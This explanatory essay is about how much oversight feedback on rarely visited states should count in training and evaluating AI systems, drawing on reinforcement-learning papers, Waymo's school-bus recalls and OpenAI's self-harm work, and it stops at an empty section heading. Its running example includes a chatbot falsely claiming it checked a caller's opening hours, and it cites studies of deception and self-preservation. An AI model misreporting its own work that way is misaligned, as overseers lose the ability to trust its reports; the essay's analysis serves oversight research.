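# How much should oversight feedback about rarely visited states count?

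## Why is feedback about rare states a problem at all?

Oversight feedback is the information people give about how an AI system has behaved, such as a clinician marking a chatbot's reply as unsafe or a school district complaining about a robotaxi. Developers train systems on this feedback, and safety teams and regulators use it to judge whether a system is fit for use. Most of it concerns common situations, because most of the system's behaviour occurs in them, and only a little concerns very rare situations, in some of which a mistake could kill someone. How much the feedback about rare situations should count depends on what "count" means and on why the system went wrong.

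### States, policies and corrections

The terms "state" and "policy" come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and getting some signal of how well it did. A state is the situation in which the system acts. For a robot, it might be the robot's position, its speed and the objects around it. For a language model, it is the text so far. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state of a software-writing agent as the original prompt plus every action the agent has taken and every result that came back. A policy is the rule the system uses to choose an action in each state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the general form, in which the policy assigns a probability to each available action.

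The visit distribution is how often each state occurs when a given system is used in a given setting, and a rare state has a low probability under the visit distribution of ordinary use. Because the distribution depends on the system, a state can be rare in the training data but common in use. For example, an agent that botches an edit on its third turn spends the rest of the session in states a competent programmer would never reach. If developers train it only on a competent teacher's sessions, it never gets corrected in those states, and in the worst case its errors grow with the square of the task's length. DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), the older method that Li and colleagues adapt, lets the learner act for part of the time and asks the teacher what it would have done at every state the session reaches. With this method, errors grow linearly with the task's length.

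The teacher here is an overseer, and its answer is a correction, meaning feedback that an action was wrong or about what the system should have done instead. The learner is the system, or the training process, that updates on corrections. An evaluator is a person or body that uses corrections and failures to judge how safe the system is. The policy often learns from the overseer through a reward model. Overseers compare pairs of behaviours, developers train the reward model to give the preferred behaviour a higher score, and the policy then trains on those scores.

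Conversations about suicide are an example of a rare state in chat. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. More than 170 clinicians gave feedback, some by writing ideal replies and others by rating the model's. They agreed with one another on whether a reply was acceptable only 71 to 77% of the time. That sort of noise partly averages out over thousands of corrections, but not when there are only five.

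One robot example is a self-driving car that meets a stopped school bus. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US car-safety regulator, the robotaxi company Waymo described cars that stopped or began to stop for a school bus, then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The state is the road with the stopped bus on it, which a robotaxi rarely encounters, and the wrong action is driving on. The overseers include the regulator and the school districts whose complaints serve as corrections.

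### What average error does to a rare state

Most training minimises an average. Write d(s) for the share of visits that go to state s, and e(s) for the learner's error there. The quantity that training pushes down is

average error = Σ d(s) × e(s),

where the sum runs over all states. Each training step follows the slope of this sum, so a state with a thousandth of the visits supplies a thousandth of the total weight on the slopes. The same holds for a reward model. The standard recipe in Kaufmann and colleagues picks the scores that make the overseers' recorded preferences most probable, and each recorded comparison enters once. If 0.1% of the comparisons concern a rare kind of state, that kind supplies 0.1% of the terms.

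A state's rarity becomes a problem when states share parameters, as they do in any neural network. If the learner instead keeps a separate entry for every state, as in a lookup table, it can get each entry right regardless of the others, and a rare state just takes longer to fill in. Suppose a learner with shared parameters has to give the same number in two states. The right answer is 0 in the common state, which gets 99.9% of the visits, and 1 in the rare state, which gets 0.1%. The number that minimises average squared error over all visits is 0.001, which is almost perfect for the common state and almost completely wrong for the rare one.

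Sutton, Mahmood and White (2015), in *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning*, illustrate the general problem with a chain of five states and a learner that has three adjustable parameters, too few to value all five correctly. The policy that generates the data drifts left, so the leftmost state gets 52% of the visits and the rightmost 3%. Making the learner more accurate on some states usually makes it less accurate on others, and by default it will mostly be accurate on the left. They observe that the field had typically assumed, without much discussion, that people care about states in proportion to how often they occur.

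Changing the mix of data can do more harm than proportional influence would suggest. Q-learning estimates how good each action is in each state, and it trains those estimates towards targets built partly from its other estimates, which makes it more sensitive to the mix. *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (2021) contains a four-state problem in which only the mix of data from two of the states changes. With an even split, the learned policy picks the right action in both. When one state's share rises past about 52%, the policy is right in only one of them, and past about 65% it is wrong in both, including the state that now supplies most of the data. This is a toy problem, but it shows that increasing a common state's share of the data can make the policy worse even in that state.

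A good average therefore only weakly limits what happens in rare states. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* starts from the point that training for average performance can leave the probability of rare, very harmful behaviour largely uncontrolled.

### A running example

Suppose a system handles 1,000,000 requests, and 0.1% of them are of a rare kind. It gets 0.2% of ordinary requests wrong and 5% of rare ones. An overseer reviews 10,000 requests picked at random.

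| | Ordinary | Rare | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 999,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Error rate | 0.2% | 5% | about 0.205% |
| Errors | 1,998 | 50 | 2,048 |
| Expected requests in the review | 9,990 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Expected errors in the review | about 20 | 0.5 | about 20.5 |

The system is 25 times as likely to err on a rare request as on an ordinary one, yet rare requests account for only 2.4% of its errors. Eliminating all errors on rare requests would lower the overall error rate from about 0.205% to 0.200%. Lowering the error rate on ordinary requests from 0.2% to 0.195% would achieve the same improvement, so a developer who looks only at average error has no reason to prefer one to the other.

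The evaluator is in a worse position than the learner. Each request in the review has a 0.1% × 5% chance, or 1 in 20,000, of being a rare failure, so the chance that 10,000 requests contain none is (1 − 0.00005)^10,000, or about 61%. In that case, the evaluator sees some twenty ordinary errors and no sign that the rare requests are any worse. With ten rare requests in the review, each failure raises the observed failure rate by 10 percentage points, so the observed rate can't equal the true 5%. If the true rate doubled to 10%, the evaluator would still miss the problem 37% of the time.

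### Three things people mean by weight

People use "weight" for three different quantities, and one correction can be high on one of them and low on another. The claim that rare corrections should get more weight is therefore ambiguous.

One is how much an error in that state matters, which is its frequency times its severity. Sutton and colleagues let the user give each state a number i(s), the "interest" in getting it right, and weight the squared error there by d(s) × i(s), where d(s) is how often the state is visited. A state with 0.1% of the visits and an interest of 1,000 then counts for about as much as all the other visits combined at an interest of 1. *Emphatic Temporal-Difference Learning* (2015) points out that the conventional update has no place for such a number, and the learner just updates whichever states it visits. The mathematics doesn't determine what the interest should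 be, and choosing it for a real system requires a judgment about harm.

Weight can also mean an adjustment for how the data were sampled. Overseers often seek out rare states. Waymo, for instance, collected data on the Austin school district's buses in December 2025, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Such data make the situation look more common than it is, and an importance weight corrects for that. The weight is the probability of a case under the distribution of interest divided by its probability under the distribution it came from, and it involves no judgement about harm. OpenAI, for example, tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, and its automated graders scored the new model at 91% compliance and the previous version at 77%. OpenAI had selected the conversations because they were likely to draw out bad replies, and it cautioned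 that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The new model's 9% failure rate is useful for comparing the two models on hard cases. Converting it to a rate for ordinary use would require knowing how much more often those conversations occur in the test than in ordinary use.

How much we can learn about other states from a correction depends on what the system's behaviour in those states has in common. In another example from Sutton and colleagues, a single parameter sets the estimated value of two states, and the second estimate is always double the first. An update that raises the first state's value from 10 to 11 therefore also raises the second's from 20 to 22. The link is visible in the formula here, but nobody can read such links off a large network. Nor can we infer them from how often a state occurs, because a state that occurs once a year can use all the same parts of the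 network as states that occur every second.

Two of these quantities are easy to confuse because both appear as multipliers in a training objective. *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error for Off-policy Value Estimation in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes the weighting of states that specifies where the user needs accurate estimates from the weighting used in the objective that training minimises. The best weighting for the objective may differ from the one that specifies the user's needs.

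Suppose a helpline chatbot gives a caller in crisis a telephone number that no longer works. The error matters a great deal because the harm could be grave. But crisis calls are 0.1% of the chatbot's traffic, and reviewers draw half their sample from them. When reviewers estimate the overall error rate, the correction should therefore count for only 0.001 ÷ 0.5, or one five-hundredth of a case. They can also learn almost nothing about other conversations from it if the number came from an old list that the chatbot consults only in crises. Now suppose the same review finds that the chatbot claimed to have checked a caller's local opening hours when it had not, and the hours happened to be right. The harm is slight, but a habit of reporting checks that never took place could turn up in any conversation.

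### One fault or many

The dead telephone number is a local fault, a cause of error confined to one kind of state. The false claim that a check was made is a shared fault if it comes from a general habit, because that habit also operates in other kinds of state, even if it hasn't produced a visible error there yet. An overseer who makes a single correction usually can't tell which kind of fault caused the error, and the right response depends on which it is.

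If the fault is local, training should fix behaviour only in that kind of state, with as much effort as the fault's frequency and severity justify. The evaluator records the failure for that kind of state, checks the repair on fresh cases of the same kind, and has no reason to revise the error estimate for other states. In the running example, a complete repair removes 50 errors. The same correction is worth more if the fault is shared. Suppose the cause of the 50 rare errors also produces a tenth of the ordinary ones, about 200. Removing that cause eliminates 250 errors, but teaching the system the right answer to the rare requests alone may leave the other 200 in place. The evaluator should then raise the error estimate for states in which nobody has yet made a correction, check those states, and allow that the fault may remain even after the system passes tests on the rare requests.

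An evaluator who mistakes a shared fault for a local one may approve a system because it has been patched, while a developer who makes the opposite mistake can make the system worse at its ordinary work, for example by teaching a chatbot to treat every gloomy remark as an emergency. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) calls the dangerous cases "uncommon, but critically important to get right." The company also tested whether its changes had made everyday chats worse, and in these internal tests users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without the added safety context.

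Waymo's school-bus failures show how long the question can stay open. The company treated them as a specific defect with a specific remedy. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its recent software fixes were enough and would not suspend service in school districts. But investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) list further incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026. "The Waymos were not learning," a critic named Pickford told The Texas Tribune, adding that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket. In November 2026, the regulator opened a review of the remedy and said that most of the incidents had happened after Waymo reported the fix complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo responded that it has had no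 school-bus citation since March, as St-Pierre (2026) reported in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*.

The repeat incidents are good evidence that the first remedy did not cover even the kind of state it was meant for. They are much weaker evidence of a fault shared with other kinds of states, because they all involved school buses. The recall filing may offer a better clue, since Waymo's account of the defect mentions features that keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles. If one of those features prompted the cars to move off, it could also act in encounters without a school bus, so an evaluator would want to examine those next.

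## What does one correction in a rare state say about other states?

An overseer who corrects a system in a rare state has usually seen one action that looked wrong. There are at least four possible explanations. The fault could occur only in that kind of state. It could occur in many rare kinds of state but not in common ones, as when a chatbot makes up details whenever a request looks unfamiliar. It could occur everywhere, including in common states where nobody has caught it yet. Or the overseer could be mistaken, and the action was fine. What the correction implies about other states depends on how probable each explanation is.

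### A worked example

Suppose for now that the correction is not mistaken, and that an evaluator initially assigns a 60% probability to a local fault, 30% to a fault shared among rare kinds of state, and 10% to a fault present everywhere. Under all three explanations, the system fails 5% of the time in the kind of state where the overseer found the failure. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each explanation by the probability of the evidence under that explanation, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Here all three are multiplied by 5%, so after rescaling they are still 60%, 30% and 10%. The evaluator has learned that something is wrong in this kind of state, but nothing about where else it might be wrong.

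To learn more, the evaluator has to check states where the explanations imply different failure rates. Suppose the failure rate in common states is 1% if the fault is present everywhere and 0.01% otherwise. The evaluator checks 500 common states and finds no failures. The chance of that is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, if the fault is everywhere, and 0.9999^500, or about 95%, if it isn't. The evaluator can almost rule out a fault present everywhere, but still can't tell a local fault from one shared among rare kinds of states, because both imply the same failure rate in common states.

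Next, the evaluator checks 60 states of other rare kinds. The failure rate there is 0.01% if the fault is local and 5% under either of the other explanations. The chance that all 60 pass is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%, if the fault is shared, and over 99% if it is local.

| Explanation | At the start | After 500 clean checks of common states | After 60 more clean checks of other rare kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
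| Local fault | 60% | 66.6% | 97.7% |
| Shared among rare kinds | 30% | 33.3% | 2.3% |
| Present everywhere | 10% | 0.08% | under 0.01% |

No number of common-state checks could have replaced those last 60. Rare-state checks are also harder to get, because a random review contains few rare requests, and in practice the evaluator has to seek them out or construct them.

The conclusion depends on all 60 checks being clean and on a shared fault reaching every other rare kind. If one check finds a failure, the probability of a fault shared among rare kinds rises from 33% to about 92%. If a shared fault reaches only one in five of the other rare kinds, its probability is still above 20% after 60 clean checks spread evenly across the kinds. It therefore makes sense to start with states that share the suspected cause of the failure. For the helpline chatbot that claimed to have checked a caller's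 opening hours, those are other requests that call for looking something up, whether or not the caller is in crisis.

### Where the starting probabilities come from

The 60%, 30% and 10% are invented. An evaluator of a real system would want to base them on how faults in similar systems have turned out, but the recent evidence is mixed.

Some errors are specific to particular states. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested seventeen fast systems that pick an agent's next action from a list without writing out any reasoning, and also asked each one factual questions about the same state, such as whether its last action had succeeded. The fourteen competent systems all chose the wrong action on the same 141 states, despite answering every factual question about them correctly. If errors were random, there would be no such states. The systems differed in build and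 training, so their shared errors must have a lot to do with what those states require.

The fault may still affect other states, though. The same researchers generated states in which the facts they asked about fully determine the right action. Models that read every fact correctly, and chose perfectly when given only the facts, scored 20 to 45 percentage points lower when they had to read the facts and choose from the full history. A weakness in combining facts will cause errors in any state that requires combining them, and those states may look nothing alike.

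The factual questions let an evaluator learn something from a single failure before testing any other state. If a chatbot that mishandled a message can't answer a plain question about what the message said, the evaluator should look for other states in which it misreads its input. If it can answer, the error is more likely in how it chose its action. For the six most accurate systems in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, 73 to 85% of wrong actions followed correct answers to every factual question. This inference holds only if the facts asked about are enough to determine the right action. If two states share the same answers but require different actions, a wrong choice may only mean that the evaluator didn't ask about the fact that distinguishes them.

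*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) scored 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including honesty under pressure and acceptance of correction. Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on the others, with self-preservation the main exception. One bad failure is therefore a reason to be more suspicious of a model in general, but only a weak one, because the correlation is between models. One developer may train more carefully than another on everything, in which case a given model's failures could still have separate causes.

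*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures how eight kinds of misbehaviour shift within a model after further training. Most of the variation lay along one shared dimension. Six had correlations of 0.74 to 0.92 with the overall shift, while deception had 0.65 and behaviour concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had 0.59. So an evaluator who corrects a deceptive answer should probably be less confident that the model has a general fault than one who corrects most other kinds of misbehaviour. But further training caused these shifts, and a fault that appears in a rare state of an ordinary model may have a different cause.

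### What the learner assumes in advance

Many learners can't keep several explanations for a correction open, as an evaluator can, because their structure determines in advance how far a correction generalizes to other states.

A learner that uses a lookup table changes only the corrected state's entry, which amounts to setting the probability that the fault is local to 100%. If other states share the fault, overseers will have to correct it separately in each one.

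The usual alternative in robotics is a reward that is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable aspects of a state such as speed or distance from an obstacle. In the notation of *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the reward in state s is

R(s) = w · φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s),

where φ(s) lists the features of the state and w lists how much the person cares about each. There is only one set of weights for all states. A correction that changes w₁ therefore changes the reward wherever the first feature isn't zero, however rare the state in which the person made the correction.

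The choice of features thus determines how far a correction spreads, as the starting probabilities do. If a feature is present only near stopped school buses, changing its weight affects only those states. Changing the weight of a feature such as "the system is unsure what the other road users will do" would affect many rare kinds of state, and changing the weight of a feature such as speed would affect every state. Designers usually choose the features before they know what the corrections will concern.

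Physical corrections show the mechanism most clearly. A robot arm carries a cup along a planned path, and a person pushes the arm because something about the path is wrong. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, set out the standard procedure. The robot bends its planned path in the direction of the push to estimate the path the person wanted. It adds up the features along both paths, adjusts its weights, and plans the rest of the movement again. The weights here measure cost, so the robot tries to keep the weighted sum low, and the update is

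new θ = old θ − α × (Φ(corrected path) − Φ(planned path)),

where θ lists the weights, Φ lists the feature totals along a path, and α sets the size of the step. If the corrected path has less of some feature, the robot infers that the person dislikes that feature and raises its cost.

Suppose both weights start at zero and α is 0.1. The person pushes the cup down towards the table, which lowers the total for height above the table from 10 to 6. The push also brings the cup nearer to a laptop, which raises the total for closeness to the laptop from 2 to 3. The weight on height rises by 0.4, so the robot now penalizes height, as the person intended. But the weight on closeness to the laptop falls to −0.1, so the robot now treats closeness to laptops as slightly desirable. It will do so on every later task, including tasks in which nobody has corrected it.

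*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) describes an earlier remedy for this side effect, which was to update only the feature that changed most. That reduces unintended learning, but the robot still has to guess which feature the person had in mind. Ngui and colleagues instead hold the robot's motion fixed and let the person rearrange the scene until the motion becomes acceptable. If moving a laptop makes the motion acceptable, for example, the robot can infer that the laptop was the problem.

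They tested this in simulation with a laptop that the robot should avoid and, next to it, a cup that it need not avoid. When they corrected the robot's motion, none of their models identified the laptop as the object to avoid, and all of them penalized the area around both objects. When they moved the laptop instead, one model learned something close to the true preference, while others penalized too wide an area. They generated the corrections themselves, so it is still unknown whether ordinary users would choose such informative edits.

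An overseer of a chatbot can use this idea by changing one thing in the prompt at a time and checking whether the failure goes away. If the helpline chatbot still claims to have checked the opening hours after the overseer removes every sign of distress from the message, the failure did not depend on the crisis. This method distinguishes between the explanations much as checking other states does, and it needs only one failure to start from.

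A robot can also look for gaps before anybody corrects it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) starts from the observation that features people care about vary little across their demonstrations, whereas features they leave open vary widely. The robot names the features it is unsure about and requests demonstrations that address them. This recovered the intended reward better than random requests did. The approach is harder to apply to rare states, because a feature may vary little either because people control it carefully or because the situation in which it would vary never came up. A robot that looks only at the amount of variation could mistake a feature that was never tested for one that people care about.

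Language models have no such list of features, so researchers have to measure how far a correction spreads. *RLVF* (2024), an early attempt to control this spread, used 100 pieces of verbal feedback, each designed to apply only in some contexts. Existing methods also applied the feedback to prompts where it was irrelevant. The paper's method substantially reduced this, with only a small loss on prompts where the feedback did apply. The method works because someone has specified where each piece of feedback applies, but nobody knows this after a single correction in a rare state.

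### Several corrections from one episode

People rarely fix everything with one correction, and corrections that make sense together can be misleading one at a time. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes two robot arms carrying a full grocery bag towards the wrong side of a table. A person can push only one arm at a time, so the first push towards the correct side squeezes or stretches the bag, and a second push on the other arm restores its shape. A robot that learns from the first push alone infers that the person doesn't mind the bag being squeezed or stretched.

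Their method scores the whole sequence of pushes together. For each candidate set of weights, it adds up the reward of the path after each push, giving earlier pushes less influence, and subtracts a penalty for the person's effort. It then compares this total with the best total that any sequence of the same number of pushes could achieve under those weights. The candidate under which the person's pushes come closest to optimal becomes the most probable.

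With nine participants and three candidate sets of weights, the method identified the right set 82% of the time. Using only the final path gave 53%, and treating each push as independent gave 31%, no better than chance. The sample is small and the results varied a lot between participants, but the gap is large. In a simpler simulated task with a single robot, using only the final path worked about as well as using the full sequence, since the person could fix the whole path.

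It is also easy to mistake related corrections in a rare state for independent evidence. If an overseer corrects a chatbot five times during one unusual conversation, all five corrections may stem from one early misunderstanding, and some may only fix problems that an earlier correction caused. Counting them as independent would overstate how much is wrong.

The timing of a correction is also informative. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. They took each correction to mean that the person preferred the corrected motion to what the robot was about to do, and that the robot's behaviour had been getting worse just before the person stepped in. The first comparison was especially good for inferring the person's goal, and the second for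 predicting when the person would intervene. Together they did well at both, even for people whose corrections were not in the training data.

Wang and Fitzgerald deliberately infer little from a correction. They assume the corrected motion is better than the one it replaced, but it may be only an acceptable recovery from a bad position, not what the person would have wanted from the start. Comparing neighbouring moments also worked better than comparing all earlier and later moments, which suggests that an intervention is better evidence about a local change for the worse than about the whole path that led to it. A correction in a rare state deserves the same caution. For example, a clinician's rewrite of the tenth reply in a conversation that has already gone wrong is a poor guide to how the chatbot should open the next one. Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used the learned preferences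 to control a robot, so it is unknown whether those preferences would reduce the need for later corrections.

### How far to trust the overseer

A mistaken correction is a serious possibility in rare states, because overseers seldom see these states and get little practice judging them. Suppose the system errs 5% of the time in some rare kind of state, and the overseer catches every error but also objects to 1% of the correct actions. About 16% of the corrections are then mistaken. If the overseer objects to 5% of the correct actions, almost half of the corrections are mistaken.

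More checks of the same kind of state help distinguish a mistaken correction from a real fault. If the correction was a mistake, the checks should all come out clean, whereas any of the three kinds of fault would produce a 5% failure rate. If the probability of a mistake starts at 16%, 60 clean checks raise it to about 80%. But this works only if the checker doesn't share the first overseer's misconception. A second overseer with the same training may object to the same correct actions, and then repeated checks make a mistake look like a confirmed fault.

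Overseers seem to be better at spotting a failure than at explaining it. In Petrova and Burden's validation study, five people rated each of 50 conversations on a five-point scale. Their ratings were close together for clear failures (standard deviation 0.33) and far apart for borderline cases (1.01). The human ratings also agreed well with those of an AI judge (correlation 0.84). But when people and the judge indicated which specific bad behaviours had occurred, agreement was very low, at 0.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Petrova and Burden suggest that unclear criteria or the rating interface may partly explain this. Even so, the result is grounds for caution about generalising from a correction, because the verdict "this reply is bad" applies to one state, and a learner or evaluator needs to know the reason for it before applying it to others.

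Evaluators can give feedback for the wrong reasons because they are mistaken about what the system did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes applying the feedback to the behaviour the evaluator believed they were judging, rather than the actual behaviour. Suppose a clinician marks a reply down because they think the chatbot invented a telephone number, but the number is real. The correction is still good evidence against inventing numbers, though not against this reply. The proposal is theoretical, and it requires a model of what the evaluator believed, which is hardest to build for situations that evaluators rarely see.

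A learner can also be wrong about what the overseer could have chosen. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging and paying more. Similarly, a clinician might write an ideal reply for a rare crisis conversation without knowing that the chatbot could have connected the caller to a local service. The learner may conclude that the clinician considered this option and rejected it.

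A learner's mistakes about which options a person had are sometimes harmless. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected loss is zero if the person would have made the same choice from the actual options as from the assumed ones, and the learner is as likely to assume too many options as too few. In their simulated grid worlds, the damage was greatest when the best option was unavailable to the person, the learner believed it was available, and the person had other options that the learner didn't know about. In the extreme case, the learner moves towards the opposite of what the person wants. Recording which options the overseer knew about would remove much of this risk, and doing so for a handful of rare corrections takes little work.

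Bobu and colleagues looked at a related problem, in which the person cares about something for which the robot has no feature. Their robot asks how efficiently the push produced the change in features. If the person wanted the cup nearer the table, they would have pushed straight down. If they pushed mostly sideways, and a much gentler push would have changed the known features just as much, they were probably after something else. The robot's confidence that it understands the push is

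β = k ÷ (2λ × (‖actual push‖² − ‖smallest sufficient push‖²)),

where k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push and λ is how much people are assumed to dislike effort. The robot converts this into a probability that its features can explain the push, and scales the update accordingly. A push that it can fully explain gets the standard update, and one that it can't explain at all gets none. In one demonstration, a person tried to keep a cup upright, but the robot knew only about distance from the table. The standard update produced a made-up preference about the table and an oscillating path, while the scaled update mostly avoided both.

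A learner that discards corrections it can't explain will tend to discard those from rare states, because they are especially likely to concern something that matters only there and that the designers never made into a feature. Bobu and colleagues also suggest that the robot could stop and ask when its confidence is low, which is usually better when the correction may concern a serious harm. They acknowledge that a more flexible learner can more easily find an explanation for any single correction, including a wrong one, and this limitation has become more important as models have grown. It may then take many varied corrections to reveal that no single explanation fits them all, and rare states supply few.

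Gaikwad (2025), in the working paper *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, analyses how many labels are needed when feedback is unreliable in a share α of contexts. Out of n contexts drawn from ordinary use, only about n × α belong to the affected share and provide information about it. Suppose α is 0.1% and overseers pick the better of two actions 60% of the time in those contexts. A majority vote over about 115 labels is then wrong at most 10% of the time, but ordinary use has to supply about 115,000 contexts to yield that many. If somebody can identify the affected contexts in advance, overseers need to label only about 115. The calculation fails if overseers are wrong more often than right in those contexts, because more votes then make the majority more likely to pick the wrong action.

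When overseers or other sources of feedback conflict, treating each as independent evidence and multiplying the probabilities fails if one source rests on a wrong assumption, as Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) point out in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*. Every candidate reward is then very improbable according to one source or the other, and rescaling the tiny products can produce a meaningless answer. They prefer to consider a wider range of candidates, including ones that take some weights from one source and some from the other, and to have the system keep its options open until it can ask. This makes the system act more cautiously and learn less from each correction. Such conflicts are likely to be common, since OpenAI's clinicians often disagreed about sensitive replies.

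*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one alarming result and one reassuring one about how much harm a slightly wrong model of the overseer can do. The alarming one is that, when actions are continuous, a model of human behaviour can be almost exactly right in every state and still lead the learner to infer a badly wrong reward. The proof constructs a person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions that appear in the data. Real people are unlikely to depart from the model in such an unfavourable way.

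The reassuring result assumes that a person's probability of choosing each action responds to the reward weights in a well-behaved way (technically, that it is strongly log-concave in the weights). Under that assumption,

expected squared error in the weights ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average error in the human model,

where c measures how strongly the assumption holds. The error in the human model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and the average runs over the states that the person visits. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments. They simulated people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control in grid worlds, and people who misjudged the physics or were still learning in a game about landing a spacecraft. They also built a model from the play of ten real people. In each case, the inferred reward improved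 as the model of the person got better, with no sign of small errors causing disasters.

Because that bound depends on the average divergence, collecting extra corrections in rare states can loosen it. Suppose the model of the overseer is very good in ordinary states, with a divergence of 0.001, and poor in rare ones, with a divergence of 2. If rare states supply 0.1% of the data, the average is about 0.003 and the bound is tight. If the developer collects extra corrections until rare states supply half of the data, the average rises to about 1 and the bound becomes more than 300 times looser. The extra corrections provide more information about rare states, but they also give the overseer's misunderstandings of those states far more influence over weights that the system uses everywhere.

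## When does importance weighting give rare feedback its proper weight?

Importance weights let an evaluator estimate an average over a specified mix of situations even when overseers deliberately sought out rare ones. The estimate can be accurate while the evaluator still knows almost nothing about the rare states.

### The weighted average

Suppose an evaluator wants the average of some quantity g(x) over requests x that occur with probability p(x). For an error rate, g(x) is 1 if the system gets request x wrong and 0 otherwise. The reviewed requests come from a different distribution, q(x). Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, derive the correction by multiplying and dividing by q(x):

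average under p = Σ p(x) × g(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) ÷ q(x)] × g(x).

The last expression is an average over the distribution that the reviewers sampled from. The evaluator can therefore estimate it by multiplying the feedback on each reviewed case by that case's importance weight, w(x) = p(x) ÷ q(x), and averaging the results.

The division requires q(x) to be above zero wherever p(x) is. If a kind of request cannot appear in the review, reweighting the others won't reveal how the system handles it. The derivation also assumes that only the frequencies of requests differ, so a given request is as likely to go wrong in the review as in use.

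In the running example, rare requests are 0.1% of traffic. Suppose reviewers check 5,000 ordinary and 5,000 rare requests.

| | Ordinary | Rare |
|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Share of the review | 50% | 50% |
| Importance weight | 1.998 | 0.002 |
| Errors found | 10 | 250 |
| Errors after weighting | 19.98 | 0.5 |

The raw error rate is 260 in 10,000, or 2.6%, which is almost thirteen times the true rate. The weighted rate is 20.48 in 10,000, or about 0.205%, which matches the true rate.

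After weighting, the 250 rare errors count as half an error in total. That is correct for the overall error rate, but those 250 errors are also nearly everything the reviewers know about rare requests. Reviewing 5,000 rare requests gives a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points for the rare error rate, compared with about 7 points for the ten that a random review would contain. The estimate of the overall rate becomes slightly worse, with its standard error rising from about 0.045 to 0.063 percentage points, because the reviewers check only half as many ordinary requests.

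The weight of 0.002 is right only if the rare requests in the review are typical of rare requests in use. If reviewers pick the hardest ones, the weighted rate will be too high, because the weight corrects only for how many rare requests they picked, not which ones. OpenAI's self-harm test uses difficult conversations, so knowing how many ordinary conversations concern self-harm would not be enough to convert its failure rate into one for ordinary use.

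### The same calculation in reverse

Now suppose the reviewers have 10,000 randomly picked requests and want to predict the error rate in a new setting where 10% of requests will be of the rare kind. The sample contains 9,990 ordinary requests and ten rare ones. Each rare request gets a weight of 0.1 ÷ 0.001 = 100, and each ordinary one gets 0.9 ÷ 0.999, or about 0.9.

The true error rate in the new setting is 0.68%. If none of the ten rare requests fails, which happens about 60% of the time, the reviewers estimate 0.18%. If one fails, they estimate 1.18%. The estimate is right on average, but usually much too low and occasionally much too high. Kimura and Hino mention experiments by Kouw and Loog (2016) in which importance-weighted estimates consistently understated the expected error.

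The usual warning sign is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would give about the same precision. The standard formula is

effective sample size = (Σ w)² ÷ Σ w²,

which here gives 10,000² ÷ 108,108, or about 925. So the reviewers have lost more than nine-tenths of their sample, and even this figure is too optimistic. A direct sample of 925 requests from the new setting would have a standard error of about 0.27 percentage points, whereas the weighted estimate has one of about 0.69. For estimating the error rate, the 10,000 requests are worth only about 140 direct ones.

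The formula misses this because it uses only the weights and ignores what the evaluator is trying to estimate. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) reconstructs its derivation and finds that it relies on assumptions that fail even in toy examples. In one example, the sample comes from exactly the target distribution, so every weight is 1 and the effective sample size equals the actual one, but the relative error still grows without limit as the event being measured becomes rarer. The formula also ignores duplicates, so ten copies of one crisis conversation count as ten cases.

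Elvira and colleagues suggest multiplying each weight by the size of g(x) before applying the formula, so that for an error rate only the errors count. With twenty ordinary errors and one rare one, the result is about 1.4, a correct sign that a single case dominates the estimate. But if the sample contains no rare error, the result is 20, which gives no sign that the estimate is too low.

A simple safeguard is to report the counts for each kind of request separately, such as "20 errors in 9,990 ordinary requests, none in ten rare ones." Readers can then work out the overall error rate for whatever mix of requests they expect, and can see that the rate for rare requests is based on ten cases.

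### Sequences of actions

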